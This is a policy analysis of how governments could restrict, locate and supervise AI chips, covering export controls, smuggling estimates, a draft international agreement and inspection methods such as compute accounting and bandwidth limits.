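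The user's government has the least power over the chips themselves. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, and according to Epoch AI, American export controls generally permit this, with limits on who the customer is and what the chips are for. If Beijing joined a ban, it could forbid its companies to rent those chips, but it could not stop the operator from renting them to someone else.

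Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of data centre projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Neither the United States nor China can exert control over these projects through the operator, so the host government's consent matters most.

### Few large clusters and many small ones

The number of sites is harder to establish than the number of owners, because nobody has published a census of AI clusters. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but that count includes data centres of every kind.

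Scher and colleagues estimate the number of clusters of each size by fitting a Pareto distribution to the data from Pilz and colleagues. In this distribution, the number of clusters larger than a given size *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^*α*, where the exponent *α* determines how quickly clusters become rarer as they get bigger. If the exponent is 1, a government that lowered its cut-off from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 100 would have a hundred times as many clusters to reach.

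Scher and colleagues do not give an exponent for their fit, and the results depend heavily on which one is used. The table shows what several exponents would imply if all 20 million H100-equivalents in the 2025 stock were in clusters of 100 to 1 million each.

| Exponent | Sites above 10,000 | Sites above 100 | Share of computing power in sites of 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 180 | About 2,000 | 9% |
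| 0.7 | About 220 | About 5,800 | 20% |
| 1 | About 215 | About 22,000 | 50% |
| 1.2 | About 160 | About 40,000 | 72% |

An exponent of 1 puts equal amounts of computing power into each tenfold range of sizes, so half of the total would be in clusters below 10,000. That is hard to reconcile with Scher and colleagues' claim that relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of chips. If they are right, the exponent is probably well below 1, and a lower cut-off would multiply the number of sites by ten or twenty-five rather than a hundred.

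The estimated number of large sites barely changes with the exponent, staying at roughly 200 in every row, while the estimate for small sites varies twentyfold. Two hundred sites is manageable by the standards of arms control, since the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

The data are also worst for small sites. Pilz and colleagues included a system only if, when it started up, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. That threshold was a few dozen H100-equivalents in 2019 and about 2,000 by March 2025, when the leading system had 200,000 H100-class chips. Any recent cluster of a few hundred chips is therefore missing, so the number of sites in the size range that would cause inspectors the most trouble has to be estimated from the curve.

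The draft agreement sets an even lower cut-off of 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. With an exponent of 1, lowering the cut-off from 100 to 16 would multiply the number of sites by a further factor of about six. The holders could then include start-ups and university departments, and few of them would have more than one or two sites.

### How scattered the chips are

Existing chips are thus spread across many sites and owners, but most of the computing power is concentrated among relatively few. A ban covering only clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents would involve perhaps 200 sites, and five companies would own much of the hardware in them. A halt to chip production would involve a few dozen factories. The ban would still take more work, particularly because inspectors would have to check what the chips were being used for, but they would have only several times as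 many places to visit.

With a cut-off of 100, the same ban would have to cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites, most of them small and many in countries with little other AI hardware. The premise therefore supports the claim of a huge difference in enforcement only if missing those small clusters would make a ban fail.

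## What it takes to restrict new chips, and what that achieves

Governments can restrict new chips before buyers spread them around the world, because most steps in making them depend on a handful of companies. The work required depends on whether a government stops all production or only keeps chips from certain buyers. Nobody has tried to halt production. The American export controls on China are the only large supply restriction with a track record, and their results have been mixed.

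### From lithography machines to servers

Stopping sales of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the best AI chips would require the compliance of one company, ASML, and one government, that of the Netherlands. The effect would be slow, because chipmakers would keep using the machines they already have. It would also be incomplete, because chipmakers can use older deep ultraviolet machines. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses them to make chips with about half the transistor density of TSMC's. Japanese companies also sell deep ultraviolet machines, and Chinese companies are developing their own.

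TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Most AI chips use versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. Some of the same processes also produce phone chips, but a halt to AI chips would not have to stop phone production. Inspectors could tell the two kinds of chip apart because AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised units for multiplying matrices.

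High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it, though two Chinese firms, CXMT and XMC, have started production. Factories, mostly in Taiwan, then join the memory and processor in a single package.

Most chip designers, such as Nvidia, own no factories, so a halt to production could succeed without restricting them. Export limits depend on designers much more, because they know who is buying. The chips begin to disperse at the last step, server assembly, where companies such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus sell to both data centres and resellers.

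| Step | To stop most of the supply | To stop nearly all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 1 company, 1 government (Netherlands) | ASML, its Japanese competitors and Chinese toolmakers; 3 governments |
| Fabrication | 1 company, 1 government (Taiwan) | TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC; 4 governments |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 companies, 2 governments (South Korea, United States) | The same 3 plus CXMT and XMC; 3 governments |
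| Design | 4 companies, 1 government (United States) | The same 4 plus Huawei, Cambricon and smaller firms; at least 2 governments |
| Server assembly | Several large companies, chiefly American and Taiwanese | Every assembler and reseller; many governments |

An enforcer needs to block only one manufacturing step, because a chip that misses any step never reaches a customer. Fabrication looks like the best step to block. Restricting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be a little less effective, since Huawei has already designed an AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, that apparently does without it.

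### A halt without China

Halting chip production is harsher than limiting exports, but in some ways it is simpler to police. Inspectors only have to confirm that a factory is idle or making something else, while officials enforcing an export limit have to track where each chip goes, who resells it and who uses it over the internet.

China might refuse to join a halt, but it makes very little of the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and would be only 6% at the high end of Huawei's confidence interval and the low end of Nvidia's.

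About 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that it stockpiled or smuggled from abroad, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028. If it smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as China produced that year, it would reach about 11%.

An earlier Council on Foreign Relations analysis, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reached a similar figure using assumptions it called very aggressive. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. Huawei still fell far behind because Nvidia's chips also improved.

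If Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands stopped making AI chips and the equipment to produce them at the end of 2026, nearly all the growth in the world's AI hardware would end, even if China carried on. At its 2026 production rate, Huawei would add less than 2% a year to a world stock of about 50 million H100-equivalents, which now grows 2.6-fold a year.

If China did not agree to restrict new chips, the other governments would find the policy hard to defend at home, because all the remaining growth would be in a rival country. China's stock of chips might rise by a fifth to a third in the first year. The United States would start with about seven times as much computing power as China, but its lead would shrink. China's consent matters more for keeping the other governments committed than for limiting the number of chips.

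### The American rules in late 2026

The United States first controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall within the limits and sold almost $18 billion worth to China. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required licences for the H20 too. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. Epoch AI notes that, on paper, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power.

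In January 2026 the Commerce Department created a way to export a better chip, the H200, to China. The conditions in the Federal Register limit a maker's shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of its shipments to US customers. Sales must not divert factory capacity from American customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* puts the cap at about 900,000 H200s. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so the cap is equivalent to about 900,000 H100s, which is roughly Huawei's entire output for 2026.

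Permission to sell the chips led to few deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) described H200 shipments as stalled by regulatory uncertainty while Beijing promoted domestic chips. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion. Chinese industrial policy and American law were both restricting the supply of American chips to China.

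Three bills would go further. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department track chips to prevent diversion, and the Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to copy American limits on equipment for Chinese chipmakers. All three were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill on 9 December 2026, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), but Congress had not yet passed it. Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from the previous year's bill.

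### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could usually rent one, because selling computing time did not count as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, decided this in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

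*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were available for anyone to rent at the end of 2025, roughly five times all the AI computing power inside China at the time. It starts from the 20 million sold by then and subtracts sales to China and to companies with no cloud business, which leaves 16 million. It then subtracts the computing power set aside for American frontier developers. Chinese customers will have rented only part of the remaining 9 million, but a limit on chip shipments did nothing to stop them renting more.

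The rule BIS issued on 16 November 2026 narrows this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a Chinese-owned company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s.

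Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must also identify their end users, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need extra licences because the department considers diversion more likely there.

The licence requirement applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it controls chips on their way to a data centre more firmly than chips already running in one. In earlier guidance, issued in May, BIS (2026) similarly said that honest data-centre operators did not have to stop what they were doing, although it reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

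To enforce a limit on renting chips, officials have to know who is using which machines, which is much the same information they need to supervise installed chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot tell how China is using or abusing computing power without some scheme for checking customers. The export controls started as a rule about shipments, but enforcing them has gradually come to require some of the same work as enforcing a full ban.

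### The agency and its cases

BIS is a small agency for this job. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for it, compared with $2.7 billion for the Drug Enforcement Administration. That budget has to cover controls on every sensitive technology that America exports, and it equals about 0.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Penalties for violations are rising, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), but the government has cut back on training companies to comply.

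In the largest prosecution so far, the Justice Department accuses Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company. The indictment traces $510 million worth to China, all within two months in 2025, and alleges that most of the rest also went there.

The other very large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reports that a federal indictment on 8 December accused the head of a Chinese electronics company that worked with Megaspeed of conspiring to divert servers.

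These two cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power in the allegations that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects, so a few investigations could stop a lot of smuggling. But both schemes had allegedly moved tens of thousands of chips before anyone brought charges. Epoch AI points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because investigators who catch a repeat offender learn about shipments that have already gone.

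Inspections can fail too. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those that reached the Chinese market.

Politics has probably mattered as much as the budget. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Singapore and Malaysia opened their own investigations because the servers had passed through both countries. Nvidia has also expanded its own sales limits and chip tracking, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026).

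### How many chips got through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimates the number from public allegations, which cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts that figure for false claims and chips that never arrived, then divides by the share of smuggling that investigators detect. It puts that share at 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

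The resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two methods use fairly separate evidence, so their rough agreement is reassuring, although either could be wrong by a factor of three.

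| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The figure from the think tank CNAS (2025) covers only one year and counts chips of all kinds. Its researchers also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though they warn that the sellers' claims are probably unreliable. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, so its estimate does not independently confirm it. MIRI's looser range of 100,000 to 1 million contains all three central figures.

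Epoch AI's central estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2025, less than 4% of the chips sold worldwide that year. That would be a very low failure rate for a worldwide limit, but it was a major failure for a limit on China, because smuggled chips made up about a third of the country's total.

Even so, the controls appear to have held China back. The think tank IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling in 2026, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below four. Smuggling at the 2025 rate would give China a little over half as much computing power as Huawei produces, on top of Huawei's output, and lower the ratio from 31 to about 20. Controls with that much smuggling are therefore much closer in effect to perfect controls than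 to free trade, at least if Huawei's production is as limited as Epoch AI believes.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. Restrictions on new chips have delayed China considerably on a budget of a few hundred million dollars a year, but China has kept developing AI throughout.

### Whether chip policy comes too late

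The policy researcher David Manheim argued in 2025 that chip production policy matters less than its supporters expect. He reasoned that new factories take years to build, so if AI advances very quickly, today's factories have already determined who will have the chips. If AI advances slowly, he expected the benefits to go to whoever uses it best, wherever the chips are. He also doubted that governments could hold back the market for long, because he thought a ban usually works like a large tax and chips would keep moving to wherever they earn the most.

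Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, replied that the delay depends on what a government restricts. Limits on chip sales in 2025 could affect Chinese models by 2027, while limits on manufacturing equipment might take until about 2030. He expected the effects to last well into the 2030s and perhaps beyond, since Chinese factories with worse machines would make fewer chips at higher cost. He also rejected a comparison with oil, because the oil industry has no equivalent of ASML's monopoly. Manheim accepted much of this and concluded that export controls probably did matter, but he still doubted policies to move chip production between countries.

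The lag that Manheim describes is much shorter for a worldwide halt to chip production than for an industrial policy meant to give one country an advantage, because building a factory takes years, while idling one cuts off new chips within months. His other worry applies equally to a halt, which would come too late if the chips already sold are enough to train a dangerous system.

### Progress with a fixed stock of chips

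AI developers improve their models partly by using more computing power and partly by finding better methods. A simple model multiplies the two. If computing power grows *h*-fold a year and methods make each FLOP *k* times as useful, "effective" computing power grows by *h* × *k*. A halt to new chips reduces *h* to 1. If methods go on improving as before, the remaining pace of progress, as a fraction of the old one, is

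ln *k* ÷ (ln *k* + ln *h*).

If *h* is 2.6, the recent growth rate of the world's stock, and *k* is 3, chosen for illustration, the fraction is 53%. A halt to new chips slows AI down less when methods are improving faster, so the fraction would rise to 71% if methods improved tenfold a year.

The assumption that *k* stays the same is weak, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which also need chips. Perhaps each improvement is harder to find than the last, and developers have kept up the pace only by running more experiments every year. With a fixed stock of chips, efficiency might then rise by the same amount each year instead of tripling. It would reach three times the starting level after one year, five times after two, and eleven times after five.

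The table applies both assumptions to five years of policy starting at the end of 2026. It measures progress by how many years it would have taken at the old pace. The middle row shows a cap that holds production at its 2026 level, about 30 million H100-equivalents a year.

| Policy | Growth in computing power over five years | Progress if methods keep tripling | Progress if methods add a fixed amount |
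|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 119-fold | 5 years | Not applicable |
| Production capped at the 2026 level | 4-fold | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |
| Production halted | None | 2.7 years | 1.2 years |

In this model, a five-year halt would delay AI by 2.3 to 3.8 years. The cap could achieve much of that delay while letting production continue, because most of the expected growth comes from factories making more and better chips each year. However, inspectors would have to verify how many chips each factory made and how powerful they were.

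The true delay could be shorter. Developers increasingly use AI to do their research, and better models do more research per chip. If this raised the improvement from methods alone to about eightfold a year, AI would advance as fast after the halt as before. Companies would also keep installing chips they had already bought.

Chip breakdowns have the opposite effect, but only slowly. The model also assumes smooth progress, whereas the decades-long delay that Barnett and colleagues thought possible depends on dangerous AI needing hardware that does not yet exist.

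### Stopping the buildings instead

Some politicians would block the construction of new data centres instead of restricting chips. The American senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025. This kind of ban is unusually easy to police because a large data centre takes many months to build, needs permits and a grid connection, and is visible from the road. Local officials could enforce much of it with their existing planning powers.

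A construction ban would leave companies with nowhere to install some of the chips they had already bought, but owners could still replace the chips in existing buildings. Nvidia says its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the Blackwell generation. An owner who replaced Blackwell chips with Rubin chips could get about five times the computing power from the same electricity supply, equivalent to nearly two years of growth at the recent rate. The newest chips may need different cooling and heavier racks, so the real gain would be smaller and slower, but it would still be large enough that a construction ban would also need a limit on chips.

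A national moratorium would also send chips abroad, because developers can train and run models in another country and several governments are eager to host them. To prevent that, the United States would have to restrict chip exports to friendly countries as well as to China, so the moratorium would require more export controls on top of a simple planning rule.

### Why the leading companies could carry on

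Export limits do not restrain the leading American developers, and to some extent they protect those developers' supply of chips, because American companies might buy the chips that China cannot. The H200 rule, for instance, forbids sales to China that would take factory capacity from customers in the United States.

A complete halt would hurt these companies but leave them better placed than anyone else. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Without buying new chips, a company with a million of them, fewer than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, could complete 4 × 10^27 FLOP in just under four months at 40% of that speed. That is 400 times the ceiling of 10^25 FLOP that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention for a single training run.

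The leading developers could also take a larger share of the fixed stock of chips, much of which is now used for other work. Manheim's point about markets implies that scarce chips go to whoever will pay the most. If OpenAI had obtained half of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, its computing power would have grown almost sixfold, which would take about fifteen months at its recent pace of expansion.

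Not all of the big developers could do this at once, and Google and Meta might prefer to keep their chips for advertising. But each could move chips from serving customers to training, or let a training run last longer. New companies would struggle to buy hardware, so a halt could protect the big developers from competition even though it was meant to slow their work.

A government could order those few companies to stop training larger models. To check that they had obeyed, it would need inspectors inside data centres that are already running.

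## Finding and supervising chips already sold

The most detailed public plan for getting inspectors into data centres is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it, and inspectors from both countries would check data centres around the world. Owners could keep their chips but could not train new frontier models, and they would have to keep any cluster above a small size in a place that inspectors knew about and could enter.

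### Two limits on training and one on hardware

Under the draft, anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit the training code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, though the technical body that administers it could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

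The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit there because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability every year.

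Inspectors can't see FLOP, so the draft also limits hardware. Any group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s has to be in a declared facility. Three standard H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit, since each holds eight chips.

The number 16 comes from how long a small cluster would take to break the training limits. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second at its peak. If a training run uses half of that, each chip contributes 10^15 useful FLOP per second, and 16 chips contribute 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, 16 undeclared chips would reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in 625,000 seconds, or about a week. The upper limit is a hundred times higher and would take about two years. Half of peak speed is optimistic for training. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, the times would be 18 days and five years.

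The hardware limit suits the rule on post-training less well. People could still freely download many existing models after the agreement, so the draft bans retraining them with more than 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen chips could do that much training in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to come down, perhaps to 8 H100-equivalents. That would double the time, but it would also mean searching for more small sites, which are harder to find.

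### From one day to two years

An appendix to the draft sets out how governments would find the chips, starting with the largest clusters. The table shows the deadline for each stage and how long the smallest cluster in that stage would need to reach the upper training limit. The numbers of sites are rough calculations for the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, using the Pareto distribution with exponents from 0.5 to 1.

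| Deadline | Clusters to register | Time for the smallest to reach 10^24 FLOP | Sites registered by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 28 hours | About 200 |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 12 days | 600 to 2,200 |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 116 days | 2,000 to 22,000 |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 2 years | 5,000 to over 100,000 |

Most of the computing power would come under supervision early. The sites due by day 10 hold 98% of the computing power in clusters of 100 or more if the exponent is 0.5, and 75% if it is 1.

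The deadlines roughly match the time a cluster needs to break the upper limit, but only for the smallest clusters in each stage. A cluster of 9,000 chips could finish a prohibited run in 31 hours, but its deadline is day 10. One such run would produce a model no bigger than many that already exist, so a delay of a few days matters less than whether inspectors find the cluster at all.

Under the appendix's plan, governments would also prepare for day 1 in advance. Before the agreement takes effect, they would already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and would have cameras, trained staff and space for relocated chips ready. Without that preparation, even day 10 would be very ambitious. In their notes on the agreement, Scher and colleagues say that clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy to find, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100.

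The timetable in the appendix conflicts with Article V of the agreement. Article V gives each country 120 days to locate, list and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, while the appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100. A government that took the full two years would be in breach of Article V for about 20 months. Article V makes governments responsible for locating the clusters, whatever owners report. The conflict would therefore remain even if the 120 days were read as the time owners have to declare their chips, and the two years as the time officials have to find undeclared ones, although the appendix does expect owners to have reported every covered cluster by day 100. Negotiators could write the staged deadlines into Article V, an option mentioned in the notes, but governments would then have longer to hide chips.

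### Which tools find which clusters

Scher and colleagues rate eleven ways of finding clusters. The table gives their ratings for a government searching its own territory. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has carried out a search of this kind.

| Tool | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Sales records | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
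| Inspections | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Interviews | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Satellites and aircraft | Strong | Strong | Partial | None | None |
| Electricity data | Partial | Partial | None | None | None |
| Paid surrender or storage | None | None | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Sting operations | None | None | None | Strong | Strong |
| Black-market monitoring | None | None | Partial | Strong | Strong |
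| Location tracking by firmware | None | None | None | Partial | Partial |
| Whistleblowers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Analysts can identify large sites by their size, heat and power supply. Satellite images show the main halls, rows of backup generators, cooling towers and electrical substations. However, the rating for satellites at 10,000 chips may be too high. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary city buildings with no distinctive features. At 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 50 to 100 megawatts would power 45,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents, while a cluster of 10,000 draws only about 11 megawatts. Governments have better sensors than the commercial satellites used in that study, including ones that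 detect heat, so they can probably see smaller sites, but no satellite can count the chips inside a building.

The operator of a large data centre could disguise the building more easily than do without electricity. Scher and colleagues would therefore send inspectors to every site with an unusually high power draw, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, to check that none had been converted into data centres. A site that generated its own electricity would need a conspicuous amount of fuel. Ten thousand H100s at 700 watts each draw 7 megawatts, or 168 megawatt-hours a day. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so the chips alone would require about 42,000 litres a day, or roughly one tank truck. Servers and cooling would bring the total closer to two trucks. Clusters of a few hundred chips use too little power to be found this way.

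To find between 1,000 and 10,000 chips, officials would depend more on records and interviews. Nvidia, other chip designers and server companies such as Dell and Supermicro have records of who they sold to over the past few years. Officials could compare these with what owners have declared and investigate the gaps. They could also interview the electricians, cooling engineers and technicians who build and run data centres. Sales records are least useful where buyers resold the chips or used front companies. In the Megaspeed case, comparing import records with Nvidia's inventory showed that chips were missing but not where they had gone.

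Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory, with searches for secret data centres as a supplement. Covert buildings may be hard to spot, and advances in distributed training could let several data centres act as one, while chips all come from a few factories. This is a good approach for future production, but for chips already sold it relies on records kept for other purposes.

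Officials can't search every office and laboratory, so small clusters need a different approach. A government could buy the chips, or let owners keep them in a supervised facility with cheap electricity. It could also pay a reduced price for broken chips, so that nobody repairs them and secretly puts them back into use. Such offers work best on people who would mostly have complied anyway. To catch the others, undercover officers could pose as buyers or sellers. Mandatory reporting has a strong rating for clusters of every size, but its value depends on the other tools, because an owner who intends to cheat won't report.

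These ratings assume a government that wants to find the chips. Checking whether another government has hidden some is harder. The United States couldn't run sting operations in China, and a Chinese official could sit in on interviews. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers and electricity data more highly for this purpose, since even a carefully compartmentalised state project involves many people and uses a lot of electricity. They would also let each government keep using its own spies and satellites. A closely related draft treaty, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have an international agency oversee each country's search. It too warns that this oversight may not expose a government that undermines its own search.

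### Moving the small clusters

Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners, once inspectors had installed cameras and other monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents, such as university departments, would have to move them into supervised buildings but could still use them over the internet, as cloud customers do.

Finding somewhere to run all these chips would be difficult. If the size distribution has an exponent of 0.7, clusters of 100 to 1,000 contain about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Running them elsewhere would take about 1.5 gigawatts of spare data-centre capacity, not far below OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. With an exponent of 0.5, it would take about half a gigawatt. Scher and colleagues accept that governments might have to build new capacity, which would be difficult within 120 days. Officials could meet the deadline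 by storing the chips, switched off, in a guarded warehouse. This would need very little electricity, but the owners couldn't use their chips in the meantime.

Once the chips were consolidated, the rules would resemble those for dangerous materials. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before anyone moved chips, and keep sites within 12 hours of an international airport. A broken chip would still count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. If a country spread its chips over too many sites to monitor, the technical body could tell it to use fewer.

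### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart describe one method, compute accounting. The operator logs every job, and inspectors check whether the log is true. They can measure the site's power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the jobs on a separate computer and compare the results. They then add up the chip-hours spent on verified jobs. If the hours left unexplained are too few for a prohibited training run, the site passes.

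At a large site, inspectors can leave very little work unaccounted for. Ten thousand chips at 10^15 useful FLOP per second could do about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. A prohibited run takes 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would have to account for 99.7% of the site's work over the year to rule one out. They would have to account for about 97% at a site with 1,000 chips and 99.97% at a site with 100,000.

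Inspectors could detect false entries by rerunning only a random sample of jobs. If an operator falsified the entries for a fraction *f* of equally sized jobs, the chance that *n* random reruns would miss all of them is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With *f* at 0.3% and 1,000 reruns, that chance is about 5%. The calculation assumes that a rerun always exposes a false entry, which requires computers that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard to achieve.

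A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips, which makes large training runs impractical. When many groups train one model, they must keep exchanging updates to it. A full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte. If each group could send only 10 megabytes a second, one exchange would take about 28 hours. In ordinary training, exchanges happen every few seconds or minutes. Text is much smaller, so the same connection could still carry a chatbot's answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and very slow ones outside them. They think data centres could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read any code.

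Researchers are developing training methods that need less communication, which could weaken limits on connections. So far these methods lag far behind. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that developers would need at least a year to get around measures like these, if they could at all, except in a period when AI itself is rapidly inventing new algorithms. The MIRI draft would also ban research into decentralised training that could escape supervision.

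These measures all target training. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as AI research. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. That assumption is weaker now. In 2026 IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, and reported that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected it by 2028. A data centre running models that do AI research would look like permitted inference to someone who measured only network traffic. Inspectors would have to know what the models were working on, which would require much more intrusive supervision.

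### Why someone has to visit

In principle, a chip could report its own location and activity without anyone having to inspect it in person. Today's chips can't do this reliably. Some have security features that a software update could turn into a tracking system, but an owner who wanted to hide a chip could decline the update. A chip proves its location with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues don't trust current chips to withstand an attack by a state.

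On-site inspectors can make up for much of the lack of built-in controls. They can count chips, check cables, and watch the exits with cameras. If they can't tell what a cluster is doing, the draft agreement requires the operator to switch it off, and confirming that a machine is off takes no advanced technology. The lack of built-in controls therefore doesn't prevent a ban, but it makes one more disruptive for owners.

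The estimated time to introduce built-in controls depends on how secure they have to be. Drawing on a 2024 study of chip security by Aarne and colleagues, Scher and colleagues expect that mechanisms able to resist a capable state that feared being caught would take two to five years to develop. Weaker versions might be available within months. If governments then waited for new chips containing the mechanisms, deployment might take another four years, but Scher and colleagues hope that technicians could retrofit existing chips in one or two, provided inspectors already knew where they were. Developing the more secure mechanisms and retrofitting chips with them would therefore take an estimated three to seven years.

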